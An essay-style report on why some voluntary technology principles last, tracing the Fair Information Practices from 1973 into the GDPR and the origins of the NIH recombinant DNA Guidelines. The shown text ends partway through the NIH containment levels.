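# Why some voluntary technology principles lasted for decades while most faded

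## What soft law is, and what it means for it to last

Soft law sets out how people or organisations should behave, but no government can directly enforce it. It includes principles, guidelines, codes of conduct, pledges and many kinds of standards. Governments, companies, professional bodies and charities all write it, and for a new technology it often appears years before any statute.

A few such texts have shaped conduct or law for decades. They include the Fair Information Practices, a family of privacy principles that began with a US advisory report in 1973; the NIH Guidelines, the rules for recombinant DNA research that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) first issued in 1976; and robots.txt, the file listing the pages on a website that automated crawlers should leave alone. Many other texts were forgotten within a few years. The safety promises AI companies have made since 2023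 are also soft law, so the old question of why some of these texts last now applies to them too.

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, has written much of the work on soft law for emerging technologies. His *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines soft law as instruments that set substantive expectations but are not directly enforceable by government. Such instruments can still be enforced indirectly without becoming law. An insurer can refuse cover to a firm that ignores a code, a funding agency can make a guideline a condition of its grants, and a journal can reject papers whose authors did not follow it. A consumer protection agency can sometimes pursue a company for deceiving the public about its own promises.

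Hard law means statutes, regulations and treaties, whose breach has legal consequences. A contract is also enforceable in court, but it binds only the parties who sign it. A technical standard is a specification, usually detailed, of how to build, test or manage something. It is a kind of soft law while its use is voluntary, and stops being soft when a regulation or contract requires it. The same wording can therefore appear first in a professional guideline, then in a supplier's contract and finally in a regulation.

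### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) replaces the simple division between hard and soft law with three scales, because that division hides a lot of variety. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who both co-wrote the paper, used the same scales in a companion article on why states often prefer soft arrangements.

Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is the extent to which third parties, such as courts or a permanent committee, have authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes over it and perhaps make further rules. The three can vary independently. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere binds its parties and is quite precise, but it delegates almost no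 authority. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War agreement on security and cooperation in Europe, is moderately precise but explicitly non-binding.

A more precise rule does not always restrict people more. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A sign telling them to drive slowly may bring them down to 40, while a limit of 55 changes nothing. How much a vague rule restricts people depends largely on who interprets it. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade". The phrase is vague, but American courts have defined it through precedent. Where no court or committee interprets a rule, the people it governs mostly do so themselves, and they have good reason to be lenient.

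The scheme classifies international arrangements, so placing three technology frameworks on it takes some judgement. The last column gives the nearest match among the examples Abbott and colleagues listed. Agenda 21, one of those examples, is a detailed but non-binding plan for sustainable development from the 1992 Rio conference.

| Framework | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Nearest match |
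|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Information Practices, as of 1973 | Low | Low | Low | Group of 7 |
| NIH Guidelines | Low as law, but a condition of NIH funding | High | Moderate | Agenda 21 |
| robots.txt | Low | High | Low | Technical standards |

The second row is complicated by the funding condition, since a university that takes NIH money has a real duty to comply, although the duty comes from the grant and not from a statute. Still, the three long-lived frameworks have three different combinations of precision and delegation. They share only low legal obligation, which all soft law has by definition. So a framework doesn't need high precision or strong delegation to last, and it doesn't need to lack them either, although any of these might improve the odds.

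### Four senses of durability

Abbott and colleagues deliberately kept effects out of their definition. If a rule counted as legalised only when people obeyed it, nobody could test whether legalisation makes people obey. Durability needs an equally careful definition, because the word has at least four meanings. A text may stay in force, meaning that the body responsible for it has neither withdrawn nor replaced it. People may keep citing it. Legislators, funders, buyers or standards bodies may copy the text or its requirements into their own instruments, which is uptake. Those it addresses may follow it, which is compliance.

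Principles can easily go on being cited without changing what anyone does. In 2007 the South Korean government started work on a robot ethics charter. Marchant notes that no final version ever appeared online, but he still listed the charter among the early examples of AI soft law twelve years after work on it began. The same list includes Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which come from a 1942 short story. Both have lasted very well as things to cite, but that isn't evidence that either changed anyone's behavior.

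Coffee certification shows a different gap: growers left a standard while it was still in force and actively maintained. Under voluntary sustainability standards, the schemes behind labels such as Fairtrade, producers may sell their goods as certified once an auditor confirms that they meet a list of requirements. Marx, Depoorter and colleagues (2024), in *Global governance through voluntary sustainability standards*, report that the area of certified coffee fell by 33% between 2017 and 2021. Most of the drop came from one scheme, 4C, possibly because it had made its standard stricter. Even if every producer complied, a standard might not work. Of the studies that Marx and colleagues review, one found no significant effect of forest certification on deforestation in Mexico, while another found that it slowed the loss of native forest in Chile.

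A text can also disappear while work on its subject continues. In 2002 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries that issues a great deal of soft law, adopted a recommendation on the security of information systems. The OECD later replaced it with a recommendation on managing digital security risk, then abrogated (formally withdrew) the replacement in September 2022. A count of texts would record two that ended, but judging whether the guidance lasted would also require knowing how much of the first text went into the second.

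### Why the question is hard to answer

Studying only the soft law that survived can't reliably show what makes it last, because the forgotten texts may share the same features. For example, the Fair Information Practices are worded generally, and they have lasted for half a century. But Marchant also found general wording in most provisions of the AI instruments he surveyed. He counted it as one of their main weaknesses because compliance with vague language is hard to measure, though he thought some of it was unavoidable in a field that moves so fast. If the survivors and the failures are both vague, vagueness alone can't explain why some lasted and others didn't.

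Failures are also harder to find. A text that worked has users, later editions and anniversary conferences, whereas an abandoned one may leave only a dead web page. This affects statistics too. Marx and colleagues chart the growth in the number of sustainability standards over eight decades, but include only those that are currently active. A scheme that started in 1995 and folded in 2003 would be missing, so the chart would understate how many standards existed in the past and make standards look more durable than they were.

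Researchers sometimes study a failure closely. *Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014) follows the rise and fall of a scheme that the US Environmental Protection Agency regarded for nearly a decade as its "flagship" voluntary programme. Such studies are rare, partly because records are lacking. The Regulatory Review's *EPA Considers Closing Down Voluntary Programs* quotes Cary Coglianese's complaint that governments have not collected the data that would show whether many voluntary programmes make a difference.

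There are also few technology frameworks that clearly lasted for decades and that scholars have documented well, and they differ in subject, period and the kind of people they address. With half a dozen proposed explanations, about as many as there are cases, some explanation will fit each survivor. Evidence for choosing between two explanations therefore has to come from situations where they predict different things.

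When a legislature copies a set of principles into a statute, the principles stop being soft law, so a researcher who counts only voluntary texts will miss some of the most successful principles along with the forgotten ones. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, for example, was aspirational and not very precise, but a binding covenant on civil and political rights later spelled out much of what it had sketched. On a smaller scale, Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) point to the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a voluntary document that became a foundation for binding requirements in several federal agencies. Some drafters plan for this from the start. When a committee of the UK House of Lords proposed a voluntary AI code in 2018, it said the code could in time provide the basis for statutory regulation.

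### What the counts cover

The largest count of AI soft law comes from Marchant's centre at Arizona State University. He and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a policy researcher there, described the results in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. The project found 634 programmes that met the definition of soft law and dealt with the governance or management of AI, published between 2001 and the end of 2019, the project's cutoff. The team then recorded who issued each one, what it covered and how, if at all, it was supposed to be carried out.

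Governments were the largest single source, creating 36% of the programmes. Alliances of government, business and non-profit organisations created 21%, and alliances of business and non-profits 12%. According to *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the same database, private firms acting alone led about 23% of the American programmes but only 1% to 2% of the European ones.

Recommendations or strategies made up 344 of the 634 and sets of principles another 158, together 79% of the total. Another 60 were standards, 23 were professional guidelines or codes of conduct, 21 were partnerships, 16 were certification or voluntary programmes and 12 were voluntary moratoria or bans. Most (82%) aimed to influence other organisations as well as the issuer, while the remaining 18% addressed only the organisation that wrote them, as Google's AI principles do.

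About 30% of the programmes, roughly 190, publicly mentioned any means of enforcement or implementation, while the other 440 or so mentioned none. This count is generous because it includes staff training, a budget line, an internal committee or a named champion as well as third-party verification, and a mention in a document does not prove that the measure was carried out. A few of the other programmes may have had arrangements they did not publicise.

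The database cannot show the rate at which programmes are abandoned. It records programmes created up to the end of 2019, and about 90% of them date from 2017 to 2019, so most were under three years old when the count ended. The oldest of that group are only nine now, so it is too early to know which will last for decades, although a follow-up could already show which have been abandoned.

### Is it true that most faded?

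Nobody appears to have published a study of how long technology soft-law programmes last, but one is feasible, because scholars have done the equivalent for other institutions. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* put the average life of a national constitution since 1789 at 17 years, and found that constitutions last longer when they are adopted inclusively, easy to amend and specific. The finding on specificity counts against the idea that vague texts last longest, though a constitution is very different from a voluntary code. *Death of international organizations* found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 no longer exist.

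The nearest thing to a survival rate for soft law comes from the OECD. Its *Standard-Setting Review* (2021) reports that 245 of the 455 legal instruments the organisation had developed since its creation, or 54%, were still in force. Four years later the OECD (2025) put the figures at around 270 of 500, which is again 54%. The great majority of the instruments are non-binding, but they cover subjects as different as tractor testing and bribery. Some of those no longer in force were replaced by newer versions.

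Being in force can also mean very little. In 2017 the OECD withdrew 32 outdated instruments, 12% of its stock, all of which had counted as in force until then. It also admitted that some instruments had received no follow-up since their adoption, or since a first progress report a few years later. Declarations from one-off conferences probably do worse, because they lack the permanent secretariat that supports OECD instruments, but this is a guess.

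*Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) reports that publication of AI principles peaked around 2018 and that scholarly and regulatory interest then fell sharply, partly from saturation and partly from disenchantment after a run of AI scandals. This is evidence about attention and new texts, not about whether existing principles are still used. A set of principles from 2018 could still guide a company's review board after academics have stopped writing about it.

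It is reasonable to think that most principles faded, but nobody has properly counted them. The claim is safest if "faded" means that principles are cited and discussed less. The one large organisation with figures has kept a little over half of its texts in force. There is no general figure for uptake or compliance, so the evidence has to come from individual frameworks and from the better-studied voluntary programmes in fields such as the environment.

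The explanations that those cases can test are these:

- General wording keeps a text usable after the technology that prompted it has changed.
- A standing body revises the text before it falls too far behind practice.
- A funder, insurer, journal or regulator already holds a sanction and attaches it to the text.
- Each party gains by following the rule as long as the others do, so nobody has to enforce it.
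- Outsiders check whether those who signed up are complying.
- Design matters little, and a text survives because circumstances favoured it or because following it costs almost nothing.

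## General wording: how the Fair Information Practices entered law

The Fair Information Practices are the best evidence for the view that general wording makes a text last. They began in 1973 as five sentences, about 120 words, in an American advisory report. Versions of them now appear in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and dozens of other privacy laws. Advisory reports rarely have that much influence. In *Willis Ware's Lasting Contribution to Privacy*, the privacy consultant Robert Gellman (2014) points out that officials often order such reports to put off a problem that is too controversial to handle, and that the problem is no longer urgent by the time the committee finishes.

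### Five sentences from an advisory committee

In 1972 Elliot Richardson, the US Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), appointed a committee to study how computerised records might harm the people they described. His department used many such systems and helped to pay for others. The 25 members included two state legislators, a union official and the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. According to the committee's report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, most members probably felt no urgency about the subject at first, but slowly changed their minds as they heard from more than 100 witnesses. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, took over as chairman in early 1973, and the report came out that July.

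*A view from DC*, a column from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), traces part of the committee's thinking to the legal scholar Alan Westin's 1967 book *Privacy and Freedom*, and the committee credited official studies from Canada and Sweden. The US Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974* (2020) attributes the principles to Ware and the committee's two senior staff, David Martin and Carole Parsons. A first outline survives in a 1972 memo, which the law professor Chris Hoofnagle later published with the transcripts of six meetings, according to World Privacy Forum's *New Privacy Resource*.

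In paraphrase, the five principles were these:

- No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
- People must be able to find out what a record about them contains and how the organisation uses it.
- People must be able to stop an organisation from using information it obtained for one purpose for a different purpose without their consent.
- People must be able to correct or amend a record about them.
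- An organisation that creates, keeps, uses or passes on personal records must make sure the data are reliable enough for their intended use, and must take precautions against misuse.

The committee wanted these principles to become law. It asked Congress to enact a Code of Fair Information Practice for every automated system of personal data, public or private, with criminal penalties, court orders against violators and a right to sue for punitive damages. It also set out pages of detailed requirements, such as an annual public notice covering nine points and a log of every access to the data. Until Congress acted, the committee wanted federal agencies to apply the rules by administrative action, and it urged state governments and private organisations to adopt them by whatever means suited them. At least one company, the manufacturer Control Data, publicly supported all five principles,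 in a statement that repeated them almost word for word and was printed in the computer magazine Creative Computing (1976).

The committee also considered and rejected a federal agency that would license data systems. It expected licensing to be complicated and costly, and doubted that the public would support an agency of the necessary size. Existing courts would have to do the enforcing.

Westin and others had defined privacy as a person's right to decide what others know about him. The committee objected that most records serve both the person and the organisation, so neither should control them alone. It therefore wrote procedural rules that gave people a say in decisions about their records, and it admitted that such rules could not determine in advance which data anyone should collect.

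### From Washington to Brussels

Congress passed the Privacy Act in December 1974, in the last days of its session and just after the Watergate scandal. Parsons had moved to the White House, where she oversaw the legislative process. *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* (Bushkin and Schaen, 1975), an extract from a compliance manual, matches each principle to a provision. The first, a ban on secret systems, became a duty for agencies to describe every system each year in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The second became a right for people to see and copy their records and to ask for a list of the agency's disclosures of them. The third restricted disclosures without written consent, and the fourth became a procedure for requesting amendments and appealing refusals. The fifth required agencies to protect records and keep them accurate, relevant, timely and complete.

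The Act is much narrower than the committee's proposal. It applies almost entirely to federal agencies and leaves business out. The CIA and criminal law enforcement agencies can exempt many of their records from it. A person can win damages for an unlawful disclosure only if the agency acted wilfully or intentionally.

Other governments were drafting rules too, so European law drew on more than the US government's work. Sweden passed a national data law in 1973. In 1973 and 1974, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted two resolutions with similar principles. By 1980, nine OECD members had privacy statutes.

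In 1978 the OECD asked a group of experts, chaired by the Australian judge Michael Kirby, to draft common rules. Their work became the OECD's *Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* (1980), which contains eight principles. Five largely match the American list: openness, individual participation (the right to see and challenge data), use limitation, data quality and security. A sixth, purpose specification, requires an organisation to state its purposes by the time it collects the data, which was only implicit in the American principles. The other two were additions, one calling for limits on data collection and the other making one party, the data controller, accountable for compliance.

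Kirby's group kept in close contact with the Council of Europe, which was drafting a treaty at the same time, and tried to avoid unnecessary differences between the two texts. The treaty, Convention 108, opened for signature in January 1981. It binds the states that ratify it and deals mainly with automatic processing, while the OECD guidelines are voluntary and also cover paper files.

The EU's data protection directive of 1995 then required every member state to put similar principles into national law. The GDPR replaced it in 2018 and applies to organisations directly. Article 5 lists the principles, and breaching them can bring a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

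### Purpose limitation in six texts

All six texts restrict an organisation that collects data for one purpose and later wants to use them for another, but they differ in how it may do so.

| Text | Legal force | When data may serve a new purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Five principles, 1973 | None, though meant for a statute | With the person's consent, or where a law specifically allows it |
| Privacy Act, 1974 | Binds US federal agencies | For disclosures: with written consent, or under an exception such as a "routine use" compatible with the original purpose |
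| OECD guidelines, 1980 | None | If the new purpose is not incompatible with the stated one, or with consent or legal authority |
| Convention 108, 1981 | Binds states that ratify it | If the use is not incompatible with the specified and legitimate purpose |
| EU directive, 1995 | Member states had to pass laws | As in the convention, but the purpose must also be explicit |
| GDPR, 2016 | Binds organisations directly | Nearly the same words as in 1995, with a list of factors for judging compatibility |

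The principles changed most when they first became law, in the Privacy Act of 1974. The 1973 principle required consent for any new purpose unless a law provided otherwise. The Act lets an agency disclose a record without consent for a "routine use", which *The "Routine Use" Exception in the Privacy Act of 1974* (Association of Public Data Users, 2026) defines as an external disclosure compatible with the original purpose of collection. Agencies write and publish these uses themselves. The paper calls the exception a "policy escape valve", although the published wording does limit what an agency may then disclose.

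The OECD adopted a similar test six years later, and every text in the table since then has kept it. The consent requirement lasted less than two years, as a proposal, while the looser compatibility test has lasted for half a century. The later texts address the same subject as the 1973 principle, but their rule is easier to satisfy.

European law has since made the test more detailed. The GDPR directs organisations to consider the link between the two purposes, the nature of the data and the possible consequences for the person, among other things. The clause itself has barely changed. Schwartz and Solove's *Overview of Fair Information Practice Principles (FIPPs)* sets the texts side by side, and the 1995 and 2016 versions both require "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". The rule on the amount of data became stricter, changing from data that are "not excessive" to data "limited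 to what is necessary".

The OECD's own principles have changed even less. In 2013 the organisation updated its guidelines, adding more on accountability and a provision on notifying people of significant data breaches. It left the eight principles as they were, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *A Review of the Fair Information Principles*.

### Why the wording could have helped

According to the argument from wording, the Fair Information Practices lasted because they were easy to reuse. There are only a few of them, and they don't mention any specific technology. They are phrased as duties, so a legislature can copy them into a statute without working out what conduct they require.

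Kirby's experts deliberately left technology out of the OECD guidelines. The OECD's earlier work had dealt with computers, and the experts seriously considered limiting the guidelines to automatic processing. They decided against it because many systems mixed paper and machines, microcomputers would soon blur the distinction further, and a record-keeper could escape a computer-only rule by going back to paper. They also declined to define automatic processing. The American committee, however, had needed a definition of "computer-accessible" data for its detailed proposals, and it listed magnetic drums and punched cards. The five principles did not depend on that list, so it could go out of date without harming them.

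Turning the OECD principles into law also took little more than a change of verb. In the OECD text, personal data "should be" accurate and up to date, and in Article 5 of the GDPR they "shall be" accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Even the law professor Fred Cate, one of the principles' harshest critics, thinks the breadth and flexibility of the OECD text help explain why so many countries adopted it (*The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles*, 2006).

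The later history of the Privacy Act gives the argument some support. Its protections mostly apply to a "system of records", a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or another identifier. That definition suits a filing cabinet or an early database, and the Department of Justice takes 27 pages to explain how courts have interpreted it. The department considers the Act as a whole flexible enough to have lasted, though it helps to administer the law. In 1988 Congress had to add specific rules for computer matching, in which agencies automatically compare whole files of records, so the general wording had not been enough.

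Congress also took specific proposals from the committee's report. The committee recommended that no agency should demand a Social Security number unless Congress had specifically required it. *The Privacy Act of 1974*, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, notes that this recommendation reached the Act. The annual notices and records of disclosures also came from the detailed part of the report. The general wording mattered more later, when people in other countries wanted the ideas without the American procedures.

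It is also unclear whether general wording helps a text last. Kirby's experts disagreed about which data were sensitive, whether governments should license data users and what sanctions there should be, so they left such questions to national law. Their explanatory memorandum states that the level of detail varied with the extent of consensus and the available experience. The right of access, on which they agreed, has several specific clauses, while the provision on whose law governs an international dispute only tells countries to work towards some principles. The wording was general partly because the experts removed whatever they could not agree on. Such a text may last because nobody opposes it, and its vagueness may only be a sign of that lack of opposition.

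### Trade, and the people who carried the text

The OECD had a commercial reason for wanting common principles. Its members feared that different national privacy laws would keep data from crossing borders, which they expected to hurt banking and insurance. The guidelines therefore restrain governments as well as data users, discouraging countries from blocking data bound for another member that substantially observes the principles and from passing privacy laws that obstruct the flow of data more than protecting privacy requires. USLAW's *Building a Privacy Program That Works Across Borders* says the Council of Europe likewise wanted a "common core" of protection so that data could cross borders freely.

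The 1995 directive put much more pressure on other countries. With some exceptions, it forbade exports of personal data to countries without "adequate" protection, which gave foreign governments a reason to adopt similar rules whatever they thought of the wording. Even the United States changed its law under similar pressure. European negotiators refused to conclude an agreement on sharing data for law enforcement unless Congress allowed EU citizens to sue the US government over major privacy violations. Congress did so in the Judicial Redress Act, which became law in 2016.

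The principles became law where there was political demand for them. Trade does not explain their first success, because the 1974 Congress was worried about its own government's surveillance of political opponents and used a report that happened to be available and widely read. Wording does not explain it either, because the same five principles suited business just as well and Congress did not apply them there. *The U.S. Urgently Needs a Comprehensive Privacy Law* (Hartzog and Richards, 2021) still called for a general federal statute.

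Someone also has to bring a text to the people who could use it. Parsons helped write the principles, oversaw the bill and then directed the Privacy Protection Study Commission, which Congress had set up to study privacy further. In December 1974 the Domestic Council Committee on the Right of Privacy, a federal body, ran a seminar with the Council of State Governments to interest state and local officials in the same ideas. In Europe the directive created a working party of national data protection commissioners, who interpreted it and restated its main principles. No single organisation looked after the Fair Information Practices as a whole.

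The Study Commission had both general wording and an experienced advocate, but according to the Department of Justice, its recommendations led to no further legislation. Its 1977 report set out three broad objectives: less intrusive record-keeping, fairer decisions based on records, and enforceable expectations of confidentiality. Cate thinks the report contained perhaps the broadest set of principles in any American document. The commission ceased to exist that same year, so it could not press for its recommendations, and the favorable political conditions of 1974 had probably passed. Cate believes, however, that the report influenced the OECD guidelines.

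### Cate's objection: survival by shrinking

Cate accepts that the principles spread, but argues that they lost most of their content as they did. His main evidence comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which from the mid-1990s encouraged commercial websites to publish privacy policies. Publishing one was voluntary, but the FTC regarded breaking one as a deceptive trade practice and could take the company to court.

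In 1998 the FTC told Congress what such a policy should contain. The *Fair Information Practice Principles* section of its report reviewed American, Canadian and European codes and identified five core principles that the FTC considered common to all of them: notice, choice, access, security (including data integrity) and enforcement. In 2000 the FTC removed enforcement from the list, leaving four principles.

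The FTC's list differs greatly from the OECD's. Under the OECD principles, an organisation should collect data fairly and within limits, and should keep to its stated purposes unless the person consents or the law authorises something else. In the FTC's version, notice comes first and most of the other principles depend on it. Cate complains that a company could put almost anything into its notice, however unfair, and still comply. He is right that the FTC dropped the limits on collection and purpose, but he goes too far in saying that data quality is completely missing, because the fourth principle, as he quotes it, requires accurate data.

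*Traditionalist approach to privacy* suggests that notices became so popular around the world because they fit a familiar style of regulation, in which the law gives people control over something and expects them to look after themselves. The American committee had rejected sole control by the individual, but its third principle mentioned consent, which later drafters could build on.

Cate then cites evidence that few people used the control that notices offered. In 2001 American financial institutions sent out about two billion privacy notices under a new statute, at an estimated cost of 2 to 5 billion dollars. By mid-August fewer than 5% of consumers had opted out of data sharing. In a survey that September, 35% of respondents could not remember receiving a notice, although the average American had received a dozen or more. About 0.3% of Yahoo's users read its privacy policy in 2002, and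 only 1% did when a change to the policy caused a public row.

Some of Cate's other figures come from companies with an interest in looser consent rules. A low opt-out rate could also mean that people were content, though that is unlikely for people who don't remember the notice. The evidence is still good enough to show that notices gave most people little real control. It does not show how many companies broke the principles, which we would need to know to judge whether the principles lasted in the sense of being followed.

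The shrinkage was not permanent either. In a 2012 framework that Schwartz and Solove include in their comparison, the FTC told companies to build substantive protections, including data accuracy, into their practices. It also wanted companies to get express consent before using data in a materially different way than they had claimed when they collected it. Cate argues that European law had drifted towards notice and consent too, because the 1995 directive listed consent as the first ground for processing. But the other principles in Article 5 still apply when someone consents to processing, so the European text kept what the FTC had dropped.

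The different versions share a name, which makes the tradition look more uniform than it is. *Genealogy of the fair information practice principles* (2023) compared sets from several institutions with the GDPR and found that their subject matter was very similar but their scope differed significantly. General wording probably made it easier for the scope to vary, because an agency could adopt only four principles and still call them fair information practices.

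### Hartzog's view, and some replies

Hartzog's IAI News essay *Privacy the dark side of control* is adapted from his 2017 article, *The Inadequate, Invaluable Fair Information Practices*. He agrees that control over personal information is essential because it supports autonomy and dignity, but objects that people have limited attention to give it. By one estimate, an ordinary internet user would need 76 working days to quickly read every privacy policy she met in a year. Mobile apps could ask for more than 235 kinds of permission. When a company offers a choice that nobody has time to consider, it also passes the risk to users, because it can treat their silence as agreement. Hartzog would save control for situations where people can use it well, and hold organisations responsible for the rest.

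Hartzog later made a more basic criticism with Neil Richards. They argue that the principles rest on the assumption that processing data is worthwhile, yet an organisation can handle data fairly and still seriously harm people with it. They acknowledge that European data protection has "undeniable virtues", but they want lawmakers to go further by banning some practices outright and giving companies stronger duties of trust towards the people whose data they hold.

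The first part of this criticism applies much better to the FTC's version than to the original. The Department of Justice emphasises the committee's idea of shared interests and compares the principles to managing a common natural resource. Martin had earlier helped to design the governance of the Cape Cod National Seashore, a protected stretch of coast in Massachusetts. Under the department's interpretation, an organisation has duties whether or not anybody reads its notices. Even Cate wants lawmakers to return to the broader early concept and add restrictions to prevent specific harms.

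An unread notice can also have some use, because it publicly commits the company to a description of its practices, and the FTC can sue if that description is false. Cate finds it tortured to treat a notice that consumers neither read nor relied on as a binding promise. But this approach gave the FTC something to enforce in a country with no general privacy statute.

The more basic criticism is harder to answer because the committee had conceded the point. Its members doubted that anyone could write workable criteria for when an organisation should set up a data system at all. They listed questions for managers to ask, such as whether the organisation could achieve the same purpose without collecting the data, and left the decision to the managers. The OECD's call for limits on collection and the GDPR's necessity requirement go somewhat further, but neither requires the purpose to be good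 for society, except to the extent that it must be legitimate.

### Neither sufficient nor necessary

General wording is not enough to make a text last. Congress ignored the Study Commission's 1977 objectives, which were about as general as the 1973 principles. Industry groups wrote privacy codes from 1997 onwards, but many of these efforts failed, according to Gellman and Pam Dixon's history, which the blogger Dissent (2011) summarised in *Many Failures*. Several internet bills of rights were just as broad and had little effect.

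Voluntary principles can last without general wording. The NIH Guidelines and robots.txt are both precise and decades old. In privacy, a specific rule on Social Security numbers went into the Privacy Act alongside the broad principles.

General wording seems to have made the principles easier to copy once somebody had a reason to copy them. That reason was distrust of government in 1974, uninterrupted data flows in 1980, and access to European data after 1995. A longer and more technical text would have needed rewriting each time, and each rewriting would have reopened the disagreements that Kirby's group had set aside. General wording helps much less with compliance than with adoption, and the FTC's version shows how it can also let drafters weaken the principles they adopt.

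The principles may also have lasted because they cost little to follow. The committee assured organisations that following them would mainly take management attention and "psychic energy" rather than dollars, and it sought no limits on computing beyond what privacy required. This could explain some of the early acceptance, but it doesn't explain the last decade well, because the GDPR attached large fines to the principles and regulators elsewhere kept using them. According to IAPP's *50 years and still kicking*, the rulemaking file for California's consumer privacy act cites data minimisation, the rule against collecting more than a purpose requires, as one justification for its regulations.

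Gellman (2025), in *Fair Information Practices*, concludes that governments converged on these principles as the core of information privacy in the late 1970s and still hold to them. By his dating, the agreement came before the OECD guidelines. Kirby's experts similarly found in 1980 that the laws members had already passed had many features in common. Most of those governments therefore had to change little to follow the guidelines, which gave the guidelines a better start than a text that tries to create agreement where none exists.

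## A standing committee and control of funds: the recombinant DNA guidelines

From the start, the NIH Guidelines for recombinant DNA research had a permanent committee at NIH to propose revisions, and NIH could withdraw its grants from laboratories that broke the rules. The Fair Information Practices had no single organisation to look after them and no penalty of their own. The NIH Guidelines have now been in force for 50 years, so they are the best case for the view that a text lasts when somebody maintains it and somebody can enforce it.

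Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, for example a human gene and a plasmid (a small ring of bacterial DNA). When they put the result into a bacterium, the bacterium copies the foreign gene every time it divides, and it may also produce the protein the gene encodes, such as insulin.

### From a voluntary pause to written rules

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus called SV40 into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The virus can make human cells in a culture dish malignant, and some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut. Microbiologists who heard of the plan urged Berg to drop it, and he did in early 1972 (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). Most of the first recombinant DNA researchers had trained in biochemistry or molecular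 biology and knew little about the routine precautions against laboratory infection.

By 1973 researchers had found easier ways to splice DNA. That June, participants at a research conference voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg, who put together a small group. In July 1974 the group published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, these were giving bacteria a type of drug resistance their species lacked, and joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids. The group also urged caution about joining other animal DNA to plasmids, asked NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

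Nobody had ever called for a halt to particular experiments in a new field. The nearest precedent was a 1940 agreement among physicists to withhold results that might help Germany and its allies build an atomic bomb. Scientists nevertheless kept to the pause, and one company that sold the necessary enzymes enclosed a printed notice forbidding their use in the experiments named in the letter. The request worked for a while without any penalty, though it applied to a small group of specialists and the people making it had stopped their own work too.

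About 150 people, including 16 journalists and four lawyers, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Some participants did not want to call any experiment hazardous, in case the pause became a permanent ban. Others feared that governments would ban the research if scientists did not seem to take the hazards seriously. Peterson quotes Berg's later recollection that the debate turned when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and requiring stricter precautions for the riskier ones. A law professor also told the participants that they could be liable for any harm they caused, which helped those who wanted mandatory safety practices.

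NIH had set up its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974, and the committee first met the day after the Asilomar conference ended. Its first full draft of the guidelines, in the summer of 1975, looked weaker than what the scientists had agreed to at the conference. Berg objected, 48 biologists signed a letter of protest, and the committee tightened the draft in December. Donald Fredrickson, the new director of NIH, held a public meeting on the draft before releasing the final version on 23 June 1976.

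### One experiment, two kinds of containment

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out the rule that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They admitted that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They described four levels of risk, from minimal to high, and two kinds of barrier. Physical containment uses equipment and careful technique to keep organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment uses bacteria and vectors (the plasmids or viruses that carry the foreign DNA) that cannot easily survive outside the laboratory. Sydney Brenner of the UK Medical Research Council championed biological containment at the conference.

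Suppose a researcher in 1975 wanted to copy random pieces of monkey DNA in *E. coli*. Berg and colleagues classed this experiment as moderate risk because they thought the DNA of warm-blooded animals, especially primates, was the most likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The researcher would need a laboratory with restricted access and lower air pressure than its surroundings, so that air flowed in and not out. She would wear gloves when handling infectious material and transfer it inside a safety cabinet. She would also have to use a bacterium and a vector shown to grow poorly outside the laboratory. Once she had fully characterised a piece of DNA, she could switch to an ordinary vector in the same kind of laboratory, or move to a low-risk laboratory when safer vectors and bacteria became available. The same experiment with frog DNA needed only a low-risk laboratory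 from the start, but it still required the safest available bacterium and vector.

They wanted scientists to defer a few experiments. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

NIH made the scheme much more precise. Its Guidelines defined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, compares P1 to an ordinary hospital laboratory. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. The Guidelines also defined three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant using K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, with certain standard vectors. EK2 required laboratory tests showing that no more than one in 100 million of the organisms would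 keep the vector's genes alive outside special laboratory conditions. EK3 also required tests in animals and other relevant environments.

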